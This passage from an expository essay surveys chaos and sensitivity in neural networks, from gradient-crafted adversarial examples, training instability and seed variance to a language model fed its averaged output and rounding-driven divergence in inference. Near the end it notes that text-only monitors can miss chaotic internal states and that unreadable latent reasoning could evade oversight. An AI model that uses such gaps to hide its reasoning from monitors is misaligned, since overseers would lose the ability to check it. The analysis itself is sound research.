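*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) measured Lyapunov exponents in networks that apply the same attention layer repeatedly, mainly to solve Sudoku puzzles. Because the weights stay the same at each step, these networks are closer to an iterated map than an ordinary transformer is. The exponents clustered around zero in networks with normalization, and only those networks reached high accuracy. Networks designed to settle steadily towards a fixed point had negative exponents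 and solved fewer puzzles.

The largest exponent of the successful networks was slightly positive, at about 0.1, so differences grow by a factor of about 1.1 per step, or roughly fivefold over the 16 steps used in training. Tomihari and Karakida also saw nearby starting states separate, which they regard as a sign of chaos. But if two runs take different paths to the correct Sudoku solution, the answer was predictable despite the unpredictable path.

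The experiments don't show that being near the boundary causes high accuracy, since normalization may help in other ways. The networks also lacked the feed-forward blocks of ordinary language models. Tomihari and Karakida found similar exponents in a language-modelling task, but with the same simplified design.

### Adversarial examples

A network can be extremely sensitive to small changes in its input, even without feedback or many layers. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labelled correctly with 58 percent confidence. After they changed each pixel by less than 1 percent of its range, the picture looked the same to people, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples.

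Even a single unit can turn many small input changes into a much larger change in its output. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, after multiplying half of them by 1 and the other half by −1. An attacker raises every pixel in the first half by 0.01 and lowers every pixel in the second half by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 to the total, so together they add 100. If each pixel instead changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 1, because random changes add up in proportion to the square root of their number. With a million pixels, the deliberate change would move the total about 1,000 times as far as the random one.

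Random testing is therefore a poor way to find adversarial examples. In the 10,000-pixel case, only about one in 10²³ random attempts would raise the total by even a tenth as much as the attacker does. A classifier can pass millions of random-noise tests and still fail on the first deliberately altered image. A proof from a verification tool covers both random and deliberate changes.

An attacker can find the right changes with the same method used to train the network. Training calculates how each weight affects the error, and the same calculation shows how each pixel affects it. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. This works only because the network's response to a small change is predictable to someone who has the weights. Adversarial examples are a serious safety problem, but they do not show that a network's output is unpredictable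 in principle, since anyone who has the altered image can run the classifier and see that it outputs "gibbon".

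## Training runs that start almost the same

Training repeats one rule, w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t), thousands or millions of times. The current weights w determine the slope g of the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), and the slope, scaled by the step size η, determines the change to the weights. Training is therefore a feedback system even when the network has no loop. It also has far more steps than a network has layers (perhaps 100), so a tiny difference between two runs has far more time to grow than a difference between two signals passing through the network.

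### When a step is too large

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss is lowest at w*:

L(w) = ½·λ·(w − w*)²

The number λ is the curvature, which says how quickly the slope changes as w changes. The slope at w is λ·(w − w*), so the training rule gives

w(t+1) − w* = (1 − η·λ)·(w(t) − w*)

Each step multiplies the weight's error by 1 − ηλ. Here is what happens with a curvature of 2 and a starting error of 1:

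| Step size η | Factor | Error over the first steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 | Shrinks |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 1, −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 | Overshoots each time, but shrinks |
| 1.0 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Oscillates forever |
| 1.1 | −1.2 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 | Diverges |

The error shrinks as long as the curvature is positive and below 2/η. None of these runs is chaotic. Even the last run isn't, because its errors grow without limit instead of staying within a bounded range.

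With many weights, the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, limits the step size.

If the loss is not quadratic, even one weight can behave chaotically. Farid gives the example L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1, each with a curvature of 2. With a step size slightly above 1, the weight alternates between two values. At about 1.24 the cycle lengthens to four values, and at about 1.29 to eight. From about 1.31, Farid found no cycle of 64 steps or fewer. The logistic map goes through the same doublings as r increases.

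### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that the sharpness of real networks rose to about the threshold, 2/η, and then stayed close to it. They used a fixed step size and calculated each step from all the training examples. Once the sharpness reached this level, the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

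Training does not diverge there, because the curvature changes as the weights move. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights swing back and forth across a steep valley, further each time. Wide swings push them towards places where the valley is less steep, so the swings die down and the sharpness can rise again. This negative feedback regulates the sharpness.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, proves that the curvature must approach the threshold under certain conditions. If one step has length d, and r is an average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by

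−(d²/2)·(2/η − r)

The loss therefore falls when r is below 2/η and rises when r is above it. Adding up all the steps gives

sum of d²·(2/η − r) = 2·(first loss − last loss)

The loss cannot fall below some minimum, so the right-hand side cannot grow without limit. If the sum of all the d² does grow without limit, and the loss stays bounded, the average of r (weighted by d²) must approach 2/η. If the sum is finite, the average need not approach 2/η. In the first row of the table, for example, the steps shrink so quickly that their squares have a finite sum, and the curvature stays at 2 although the threshold is 20.

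Farid studied behavior at the edge by training a very small transformer with 56 step sizes between 0.02 and 4, for each of three seeds. A seed is the number that starts the software's random-number generator, and here it determined both the initial weights and the data. For each seed, 48 of the 56 step sizes worked. In these 144 runs, the final sharpness was typically 7 percent above 2/η and never more than 21 percent above. The loss alternated almost perfectly between higher and lower values when the steps were small, and fluctuated more irregularly when they were larger.

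In 26 runs, Farid also calculated how fast small differences between nearby sets of weights grow. The fastest growth was 1.9 percent per two steps, and in some runs there was none. Even at the fastest rate, a difference would take more than 70 steps to double, whereas in the logistic map at r = 4 it doubles every step on average. Farid calls these dynamics "neutral or weakly chaotic". Most developers use small random batches and a changing step size, so these growth rates may not apply to large models.

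### A fractal boundary

Step sizes that work and step sizes that fail do not always form two separate ranges. For one of Farid's seeds, training diverged at a step size of 1.68 but succeeded at 2.47.

*Neural network training makes beautiful fractals* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) contains images of this boundary for a network with 16 inputs, one layer of 16 hidden units and a separate step size for each of its two sets of weights. Each pixel represents a complete training run. Its horizontal position gives the first step size, its vertical position the second, and its colour shows whether the run converged or diverged. All runs started from the same weights and used the same data.

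When Sohl-Dickstein magnified the boundary, he found new detail at every scale until the computer's 16-digit numbers could no longer distinguish neighbouring pixels. He found similar patterns with other activation functions, with less data and with random batches. The Mandelbrot set, the best-known fractal, comes from a similar procedure. A computer repeats the rule z → z² + c and colours each value of c according to whether z stays bounded.

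Very close to such a boundary, a run can fail even if runs at neighbouring settings succeeded. This matters because the settings that train fastest usually lie near the boundary. Far from it, the outcome is easy to predict. Engineers can also see a failure as it happens, because the loss rises sharply. Farid recounts that when the loss suddenly jumped during the training of Google's language model PaLM, its developers went back to an earlier copy of the weights and skipped some of the data. The images show only whether training succeeds, not what a successfully trained network will do.

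### Changing a single weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how different two successful training runs can become. For each pair of runs, they trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, copied it at a chosen step, and changed the copy's weights very slightly. Both networks then continued training on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness identical, so any later difference between them came from that one change.

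At the end of training, the researchers mixed the two networks' weights in various proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. A rise in loss between the two networks, called a barrier, means that they lie in different valleys of the loss landscape. A change of 0.01 percent at the start, or a change to a single weight, was enough to produce a high barrier. Reordering one network's units to match the other's did not remove the barrier, so the two were probably not the same network with its units rearranged.

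The sensitivity faded quickly. The same changes had much less effect when the researchers made them 0.5 percent of the way through training, after about 125 of 25,000 steps. In the second half of training, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights still produced a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in step size at the start made training more stable but did not eliminate the early sensitivity.

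Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between the two sets of weights and did not find it. So despite the paper's title, this is not chaos as defined for the logistic map, and the formula for the prediction horizon does not apply. The small change affects which valley the network ends up in, and later steps mostly keep it there.

Language models can also be sensitive to small weight changes later in training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. At step 2,000, they copied the model, made a change of size 10⁻⁵ to the copy's weights, and trained both versions on the same data. After 200 more steps, the two versions differed on the most likely next token in 35.7 percent of cases. When both generated text by always choosing the most likely token, fewer than 1 percent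 of their outputs were identical. Their average loss was nearly the same.

How far the versions diverged depended heavily on when they split. After 1,000 further steps, the versions that split at step 2,000 predicted different next tokens in about 27 percent of cases, compared with only 1 to 1.5 percent for those that split at step 4,000. With other seeds, the sensitive period came at other times. The system's state also includes running averages of past slopes, which the training software keeps, and small changes to these had about as much effect as changes to the weights.

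Near-ties explain how so many predictions can change while the loss does not. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 51 and 49 percent, a tiny change can reverse their order while hardly affecting the loss. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 of 200 answers changed, but both versions scored 56 percent. Each question has two options, so the model was doing little better than guessing, and many of its answers were probably near-ties.

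The effect was much weaker when Liu and colleagues continued training OLMo-1B, a better-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. After 1,000 steps, the two versions disagreed on 2.3 percent of next tokens and wrote identical texts 64 percent of the time.

### Almost the same accuracy

Tiny changes can produce different networks, but those networks usually perform about equally well on ordinary test data. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, first published as *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on the same photographs, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42 percent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

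Most of this small gap was luck. Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that if the networks were tested on unlimited images of the same kind, their accuracies would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

The runs differ in which images they get wrong. Of the networks, 36.2 percent classified one test image correctly and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. 21.83 percent got both right, close to the 21.97 percent expected if the two results were independent. Knowing these rates isn't enough to predict which of the two images a particular untested network will get right. Over thousands of images, though, these differences average out.

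Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size with different seeds generally reached similar accuracy, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss had suddenly jumped during training. Agreement between runs on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model.

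### Forecasting the loss of a larger model

Developers can even forecast the loss of a model before they train it. They train several smaller models and fit a scaling law, which in a common form is

L = L* + α·C^β

C is the computation used in training, L* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and α and β are fitted numbers. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) found β = −0.091 for one family of models. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies the removable part of those models' loss by 10^−0.091, or about 0.81.

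Bu and colleagues also forecast how the loss falls during training. If developers scale the training settings properly, the loss curves of small and large models have nearly the same shape. The scaling law then predicts the final loss. The researchers used models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to predict the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that rescaled curves from models of different sizes can differ by less than the random variation between seeds.

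These predictions about a feedback system with billions of variables succeeded, but the 7-billion-parameter model was less than twice the size of the largest model used for the forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

A forecast of the loss is also not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that as the loss falls smoothly, performance improves on some tasks but stays flat or gets worse on others. They trained a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from the records of earlier models. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

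### Differences on unfamiliar inputs

The reassuring results about seeds mostly concern test data that resemble the training data. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The standard deviation of their true accuracies was about 0.03 points on new photographs of the same kind, but 0.26 points, more than seven times as large, on sketches of the same types of object. Among 50 such networks, the best and worst would typically differ by more than a point in accuracy on sketches.

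Yang and Park (2026) found much larger differences in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text contained facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere.

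Before fine-tuning, the losses of all 278 models were within 5 percent of each other. Afterwards, their median accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind was 89 percent, but on questions that mixed cities from both groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent. A low loss was little help in picking out the models that did best on the mixed questions. The 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the top 15, about as many as 27 models chosen at random would.

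The differences came from the models' internal maps of the world. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park supplied the cities' true coordinates to the inner layers, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 percent. Coordinates assigned to the wrong cities made no difference. Copying a good model's internal map into two poor models also helped, but training them to imitate its outputs did not. A developer comparing the models' answers to familiar questions could therefore miss such a difference, but examining their internal states might reveal it.

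These were tiny models in an artificial world, but seeds can matter in larger ones too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. It reports that accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or method, which invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. How much the seed matters depends on what one measures, though, since with all three seeds the model always reasoned in Greek and its reasoning had a similar length.

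The results of a safety test on one model may not hold for a second model trained the same way from a different seed, particularly on unusual inputs. However, this uncertainty is about models that haven't been trained yet. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and testers can examine the model that people will use.

### Models trained on their own output

Training and text generation can also form a larger loop, in which developers train each new model on text written by the previous one. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how models can deteriorate in this loop, a process they called model collapse.

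A very simple model shows the mechanism. It learns only how often each word occurs in a text of, say, 1,000 words, then writes a new text of the same length by picking words at random with those frequencies. A word that occurs once in the original has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the new text. If it is absent, the next model, trained on the new text, gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. Common words can disappear too, but they usually take much longer.

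One can measure a text's variety as the probability V that two words picked from it at random are different. On average, each generation changes it to

V(k+1) = (1 − 1/n)·V(k)

With 1,000 words, about 37 percent of the variety remains after 1,000 generations, and less than 1 percent after 5,000. Eventually the text is a single word repeated. Real models can deteriorate much faster, because they also make mistakes that the next model learns. In an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, a ninth-generation language model responded to a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

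Keeping the original data prevents the collapse. Suppose each new model learns from the original text and all the texts generated since. The first generated text makes up half of the collection when it is added, the second a third, and the third a quarter, so each has less influence than the one before. The average loss of variety is then 1/(4n) in the first generation, 1/(9n) in the second and 1/(16n) in the third. The total stays below 0.65/n however many generations follow, which is less than the first method loses in a single generation. No original word can disappear, because the original text stays in the collection.

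In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for a simple statistical model. In experiments with language models and image generators, they also found that replacing the original data with generated data led to collapse, while adding generated data to the original data avoided it.

Model collapse is a drift in a predictable direction, not chaos. Two slightly different starting texts lose variety at the same average rate, and both end up as one repeated word. Nobody can predict which word, because the words are picked at random, not because a small error has grown. But we do know each word's chance of being the last one left, which equals its share of the original text.

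Developers can also change the direction of the drift by choosing which outputs to keep. The next model may become better at solving mathematical problems if they train it only on computer-checked solutions. If they instead keep the outputs readers like best, the models will drift towards what readers like, whether or not those outputs are true.

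## A language model fed its own averaged output

A language model can be chaotic after training, when its weights are fixed. The clearest demonstration is in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026). In ordinary text generation, the software picks one token and feeds it back to the model. Jones's loop instead feeds back an average of all the tokens the software could have picked.

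### How the loop works

A language model stores an embedding for each token, which is the list of numbers that enters the first layer when the model reads that token. Jones mostly studied Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. It has 151,936 tokens, and each embedding contains 896 numbers. One step of the loop works like this:

1. The model reads a fixed prompt, followed by a list x of 896 numbers in the place of the next token's embedding.
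2. The model calculates a probability for every token that might come next.
3. The software multiplies each token's embedding by its probability and adds up the results.
4. This average becomes the new x, and the model reads it after the same prompt.

For example, if "question" has a probability of 60 percent and "existence" has 40 percent, the new x lies between their embeddings, a little closer to "question".

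The loop applies the same deterministic rule at every step, so it is an iterated map, x(t+1) = F(x(t)). An average of embeddings cannot fall outside their range, so the state stays bounded, which is necessary for chaos.

Jones turned the loop into text by recording the most probable token at each step, though the model is fed the averaged output rather than that token. As the temperature approaches zero, almost all the probability usually goes to one token. The loop then becomes ordinary generation by a model that receives only the prompt and its last token.

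Jones varied the temperature and steered the model, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state at a middle layer. One list was the average difference between the model's internal states for eight philosophical sentences and for eight neutral ones. The steering was usually weak, at most 12 percent of the typical size of the internal state. Steering strength plays a similar role to r in the logistic map.

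### Why competing tokens matter

The derivative of the loop says how one step changes a small difference in x. For this model it is

DF = (1/T) · Σ · J

where T is the temperature, J is the Jacobian of the network, and Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's own probabilities. J says how a small change in x alters the network's final internal state, and Σ/T says how that alteration moves the average. Models with separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens need a slightly different covariance.

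Suppose there are only two tokens, and their embeddings are the numbers +1 and −1. If the first token has probability p, the covariance is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p = 0.5 and about 0.04 when p = 0.99. At the same temperature, a small change in the network's final state therefore moves the average about 25 times as far when the tokens are equally likely as when one has probability 0.99.

Temperature affects sensitivity in two ways. Raising it makes the tokens compete more evenly, which increases Σ, but it also reduces 1/T. Here is the result if the model's score for the first token is 1 higher than its score for the second:

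| Temperature | Probability of first token | Covariance | Covariance divided by temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 52% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The loop is most sensitive at intermediate temperatures. Jones proved that the loop always converges to a single fixed point at high enough temperatures, but the proof applies only to temperatures in the thousands or higher. In four long scans without steering, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

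Jones also proved that if the network passed x through unchanged, this model's loop could neither become chaotic nor enter a cycle, so competition between tokens is not enough for chaos. But competition explains most of the effect of steering. In chaotic loops, the stage that turns the network's final state into an average amplified relative differences about 13 times more per step than in nearly unsteered loops at the same temperature, while the network itself amplified them about equally in both. The evidence was less clear for a model with 7 billion parameters.

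### How common is chaos?

Jones tested fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Changing only the temperature produced chaos in eleven of the fourteen models that use all their parameters for every token.

A loop counted as chaotic if small differences grew and the state did not repeat within a set number of steps, usually 32. The share of chaotic loops depended heavily on which settings Jones scanned:

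| Model | Steering strength | Temperature | Share of settings that were chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −12% to 12% | 0.1 to 2 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6% to 8.2% | 0.68 to 0.91 | 54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6% to 12% | 1.3 to 1.9 | 21% |

In a closer scan of part of the second region, 30 percent of settings produced chaos. Jones chose the narrow regions after looking at earlier scans, so the percentages of chaotic settings in them don't show how common chaos is in general. Some of the chaos was temporary. When Jones ran 192 of the chaotic loops from the closer scan for 100,000 steps, about a quarter settled into a cycle.

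Steering in random directions also made 8 to 13 percent of the wide range chaotic, so the philosophical content of the steering was not important. Jones found chaotic settings in the small model for all 19 prompts tried, including prompts made of a single random list of numbers, but these settings differed between prompts. Larger models were not always more stable. A 14-billion-parameter model was chaotic at more temperatures than its 7-billion-parameter relative on all eight test prompts, but a steered 72-billion-parameter model was chaotic at only 6 of 1,024 settings.

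### From a repeated phrase to chaos

Many settings between the chaotic ones produce repeating text. At one of them, the small model repeats a three-step cycle in which the most probable tokens are a blank line, "The" and "existence". As Jones increased the steering strength, the cycle doubled to six steps, then 12, then 24, and eventually became chaotic. The first doublings changed only the probabilities of the words, not the words themselves.

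The logistic map goes through the same doublings. In both systems, each interval between doublings is shorter than the one before, by a factor that approaches 4.6692 (Feigenbaum's constant). Jones followed the language model through nine doublings, and the last measured factor was 4.6688.

A system of 896 numbers can behave so much like a system of one number because, over a full cycle near the later doublings, the loop shrinks differences in every direction but one almost to nothing. Jones measured the four largest Lyapunov exponents at three chaotic settings, and only the largest was positive.

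Jones also proved that some cycles exist, using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. At one setting, the loop has an eight-step cycle that attracts nearby states. At another, it has both a two-step cycle that writes "is it" forever and a three-step cycle that writes "The existence" forever. The starting state determines which of these two the loop reaches, with the same weights, prompt, steering and temperature.

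These guarantees hold for an unlimited number of steps of a complete trained transformer. But the proof covers only starting states within about 10⁻²⁰⁵ of the "is it" cycle, and within an even smaller distance of the other cycle. In ordinary runs, the loop reached both cycles from much further away. Jones has no such proof of chaos; the evidence for it comes from long computer runs.

### What a rounding error can change

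Graphics processors usually handle requests in batches, and a different batch can change the order in which they add the same numbers. Because computers round after each addition, (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c). Jones used this to test how chaos affects rounding errors.

The test used 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the small model. Each loop ran twice for 1,500 steps in 64-bit arithmetic, from the same starting state but in different batches. During the last 500 steps, the two runs produced different text in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs diverged at about the time their Lyapunov exponents implied.

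When Jones kept the calculations in the same order, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even for the chaotic loops, so an exact copy can still predict those loops. In 16-bit arithmetic, changing the batch made repeated runs diverge within a step or two, even for most periodic loops.

At the largest exponents Jones found in unsteered 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, an error of one millionth grows to full size in about 15 to 50 steps. Jones concludes that even a complete explanation of a single pass through the network would not be enough to predict a long trajectory, because such explanations describe the state with a few features and leave out most of its digits.

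Two chaotic copies can also synchronize with each other. Jones replaced each copy's average with a mixture that contained a share c of the other's. The mixing multiplies a small difference between the copies by 1 − 2c at each step, on top of the loop's own stretching. The difference should therefore shrink on average if c is greater than ½(1 − e^(−λ)), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. This threshold is about 5 percent for the least chaotic of three loops and 18 percent for the most chaotic. The measured growth rates agreed well with this theory, but some pairs above the threshold still separated briefly, and others settled into cycles with different text.

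### Predicting how long a phrase will last

At a certain steering strength, the "is it" cycle meets an unstable cycle and both disappear. Just beyond that strength, the state still changes very little from one "is it" to the next, so the loop may repeat the phrase many times before it moves on. Jones predicted the number of repetitions with the formula

u(t+1) = u(t) + a·ε + b·u(t)²

Here u is the position of the state along the one direction that matters, t counts repetitions, and ε is how far the steering strength is past the point where the cycle disappears. a and b are calculated from the network's derivatives rather than fitted to earlier runs. They have the same sign, so u always moves in the same direction, most slowly near u = 0.

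The formula predicts that the state will take 71 repetitions to cross a chosen interval when ε = 0.00001, and 14 when ε = 0.0001. Both predictions matched the number of repetitions the network took.

Jones then found four other points where a cycle disappears and made 48 forecasts before running the tests. In 42 cases, the forecast was within one repetition of the result. All six misses were at the same point, where the loop moved on 3 to 5 percent sooner than predicted. These results are for a version of the formula that Jones adopted as the main one only after the first 24 tests. That version was within one repetition in all of the first 24 tests and in 18 of the next 24.

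In these tests, Jones chose where the state entered the interval. When the loop ran freely, the entry point varied, and the formula doesn't predict it. Even with the entry point measured, some forecasts were off by as much as 71 percent, although the typical error was 4 to 8 percent.

### A chaotic state with a repeating text

One of Jones's loops was chaotic but produced completely regular text. For this loop, Jones steered the small model with the difference between hostile and kind sentences, at a temperature of about 1.55. Throughout 2,000 measured steps, the most probable tokens followed the same cycle of seven:

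"I", "!", "Yes", "heels", a double line break, "pee", another double line break

Small differences in the state grew at a rate of 0.091 per step, so they nearly doubled with each repetition of the text. The probability of the last double line break varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating. Plotting this probability against its value one repetition later gives a curve with a single hump, much like the graph of the logistic map.

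Someone who knew this probability to nine decimal places could predict it for only about 26 repetitions. After that, they would know little more than the range it stays in, but they could still predict the text. Counting from an "I", for example, the 1,900th token is "Yes", because 1,900 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

Both are possible because the text keeps only a small part of the information in the state. The state moves in a fixed order through seven separate groups of values, one for each position in the text. It moves chaotically within each group, but never far enough to change which token is most probable. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse rules for cellular automata similarly leave out detail.

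Jones examined 1,400 temperatures with the same steering and found chaos at 182 of them. The text repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps at 65 of those 182 temperatures, but not at the other 117. Elsewhere, a chaotic loop switched irregularly between paragraphs reading "The question" and "The existence".

A positive Lyapunov exponent inside a language model is therefore not enough to show that its text is unpredictable, because the growing differences may not change which tokens appear. The text can also be regular when the internal state is not, so a monitor with access only to the text would wrongly classify this loop as periodic.

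The regularity also depends on always printing the most probable token. The last double line break has only about a quarter of the probability, so the text would keep changing if the software instead sampled the printed tokens according to their probabilities. The underlying chaotic motion would be exactly the same, as long as the model still read only the average.

### Reasoning methods with similar loops

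The loop differs from normal use of a language model because its prompt never changes and its memory contains only the last average. Most of the detailed analysis also concerns one small, steered model. Chaos doesn't require steering, however, and more memory doesn't necessarily prevent it. A 7-billion-parameter model given its last 8 or 16 averages was chaotic at more than four-fifths of the tested temperatures, compared with one-third when given only the last one. Jones does not claim that ordinary generation, with its growing context and randomly chosen tokens, is chaotic in this sense.

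The most similar practical method is Soft Thinking, which Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) designed to let a model consider several lines of reasoning at once. The model reads averaged embeddings while it reasons, then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Unlike Jones's loop, Soft Thinking leaves out improbable tokens, keeps all earlier averages in the context, and stops when the model has been confident for several steps in a row. Zhang and colleagues reported up to 2.5 percentage points higher accuracy and up to 22 percent less text than with ordinary reasoning.

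In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested three models and found that each had lower average accuracy when fed its own averaged output than with ordinary sampling. The models mostly behaved as if they had read only the most probable token in each average. Adding randomness to the averages improved the results.

A simplified loop with two tokens, A and B, helps explain why averages often fail to keep several possibilities open. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, describes the mixture by a number u, which is 1 for pure A, −1 for pure B and 0 for an equal mixture. If neither token has a built-in advantage, each step gives

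u(t+1) = tanh(L·u(t)/2)

L measures how strongly each token favours its own continuation. If L stays below 2, every mixture approaches even odds, so the model loses the information about which token was ahead. If L is above 2, the leading token comes to dominate, reaching about 98 percent of the mixture at L = 4. Backour measured L in two trained models and found that it was mostly above 2. With a constant L, this loop always settles, so feeding back averages does not by itself produce chaos.

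Jones also tested whether changing the batch affects the answers from Soft Thinking. In three reasoning models, changing the batch altered 15 to 29 percent of answers to school mathematics problems, compared with 10 to 22 percent for ordinary sampled reasoning. Nearly all the changes occurred on problems where the model ran out of space for its reasoning or answer. When the model finished within the limits, 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers changed, and none of 477 ordinary ones did. In separate tests of ordinary sampled answers to multiplication problems, Jones found no loss of accuracy linked to chaos after accounting for the difficulty of the problems.

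Other methods feed back the network's internal state without averaging tokens. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how, in Coconut, the final internal state at one position becomes the input at the next, with no word chosen in between. Jones's formula relies on the covariance of competing tokens, which plays no part here, so we can't use it to infer whether such a loop is chaotic.

Recurrent-depth models instead apply the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token. Jones tested one of them, Huginn, and found that it either converged or oscillated but was not chaotic. The answer can still depend on when the loop stops. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) describes models for mazes and Sudoku whose internal state stays within bounds but never settles, so their predicted solution can keep changing as the loop continues.

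OpenAI's Astra model also uses recurrent depth, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that safety researchers worry the model's new architecture could make its reasoning harder to monitor. That concern doesn't depend on chaos, because reasoning that never appears as text is hard to read even if the internal state always converges.

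## A language model reading the text it has just written

When a language model reads single tokens rather than averages of them, a tiny difference inside the network changes the text only if it changes which token the model chooses. The text then differs by at least one token.

### From a rounding error to a different word

The model gives every possible token a score, and at temperature zero the software picks the token with the highest score. Each score is a sum of many numbers, and rounding makes it depend slightly on the order of addition, as in Jones's tests with different batches.

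Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for "know" is 1 plus four terms of 0.004. If the computer starts with the 1, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, so the score stays at 1.00. If it adds the small terms first, they make 0.016, and the total of 1.016 rounds to 1.02. If "have" scores 1.01, the order of addition determines which word appears.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the same question on differently configured hardware. Both runs wrote the same text up to a certain point. For the next word, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the other gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent.

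Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state exactly when a rival token B overtakes the leading token A:

change in B's score − change in A's score > A's original lead

They ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats and compared the texts. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching formats typically moved a score by about 0.026. The texts diverged for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. Where they diverged, the top token's median lead over the runner-up was only about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two tokens were exactly tied in one format. In the texts that stayed the same, the median lead was 5.9. The rounding errors inside the network were about equally large in both groups, so the divergence depended on the size of the lead.

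After the first changed token, the two texts can diverge without further rounding errors. One contains "have" where the other contains "know", so each run calculates its next probabilities from a different text. The changed token stays in the context and affects every later choice, directly or through the tokens that follow it.

### One prompt, eighty texts

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines measured how often this happens. They gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York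 City.

Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of additions to the timing of a graphics processor's many parallel calculations. Thinking Machines disputes this because the results matched to the last bit when He and colleagues repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor. The order changes because the size of a server's batches varies with how many other people are using the service at that moment. When a batch is small, the software may split each sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy, and this changes which numbers it adds first. The system is therefore deterministic for the operator, who can see all the requests, but not for a single user.

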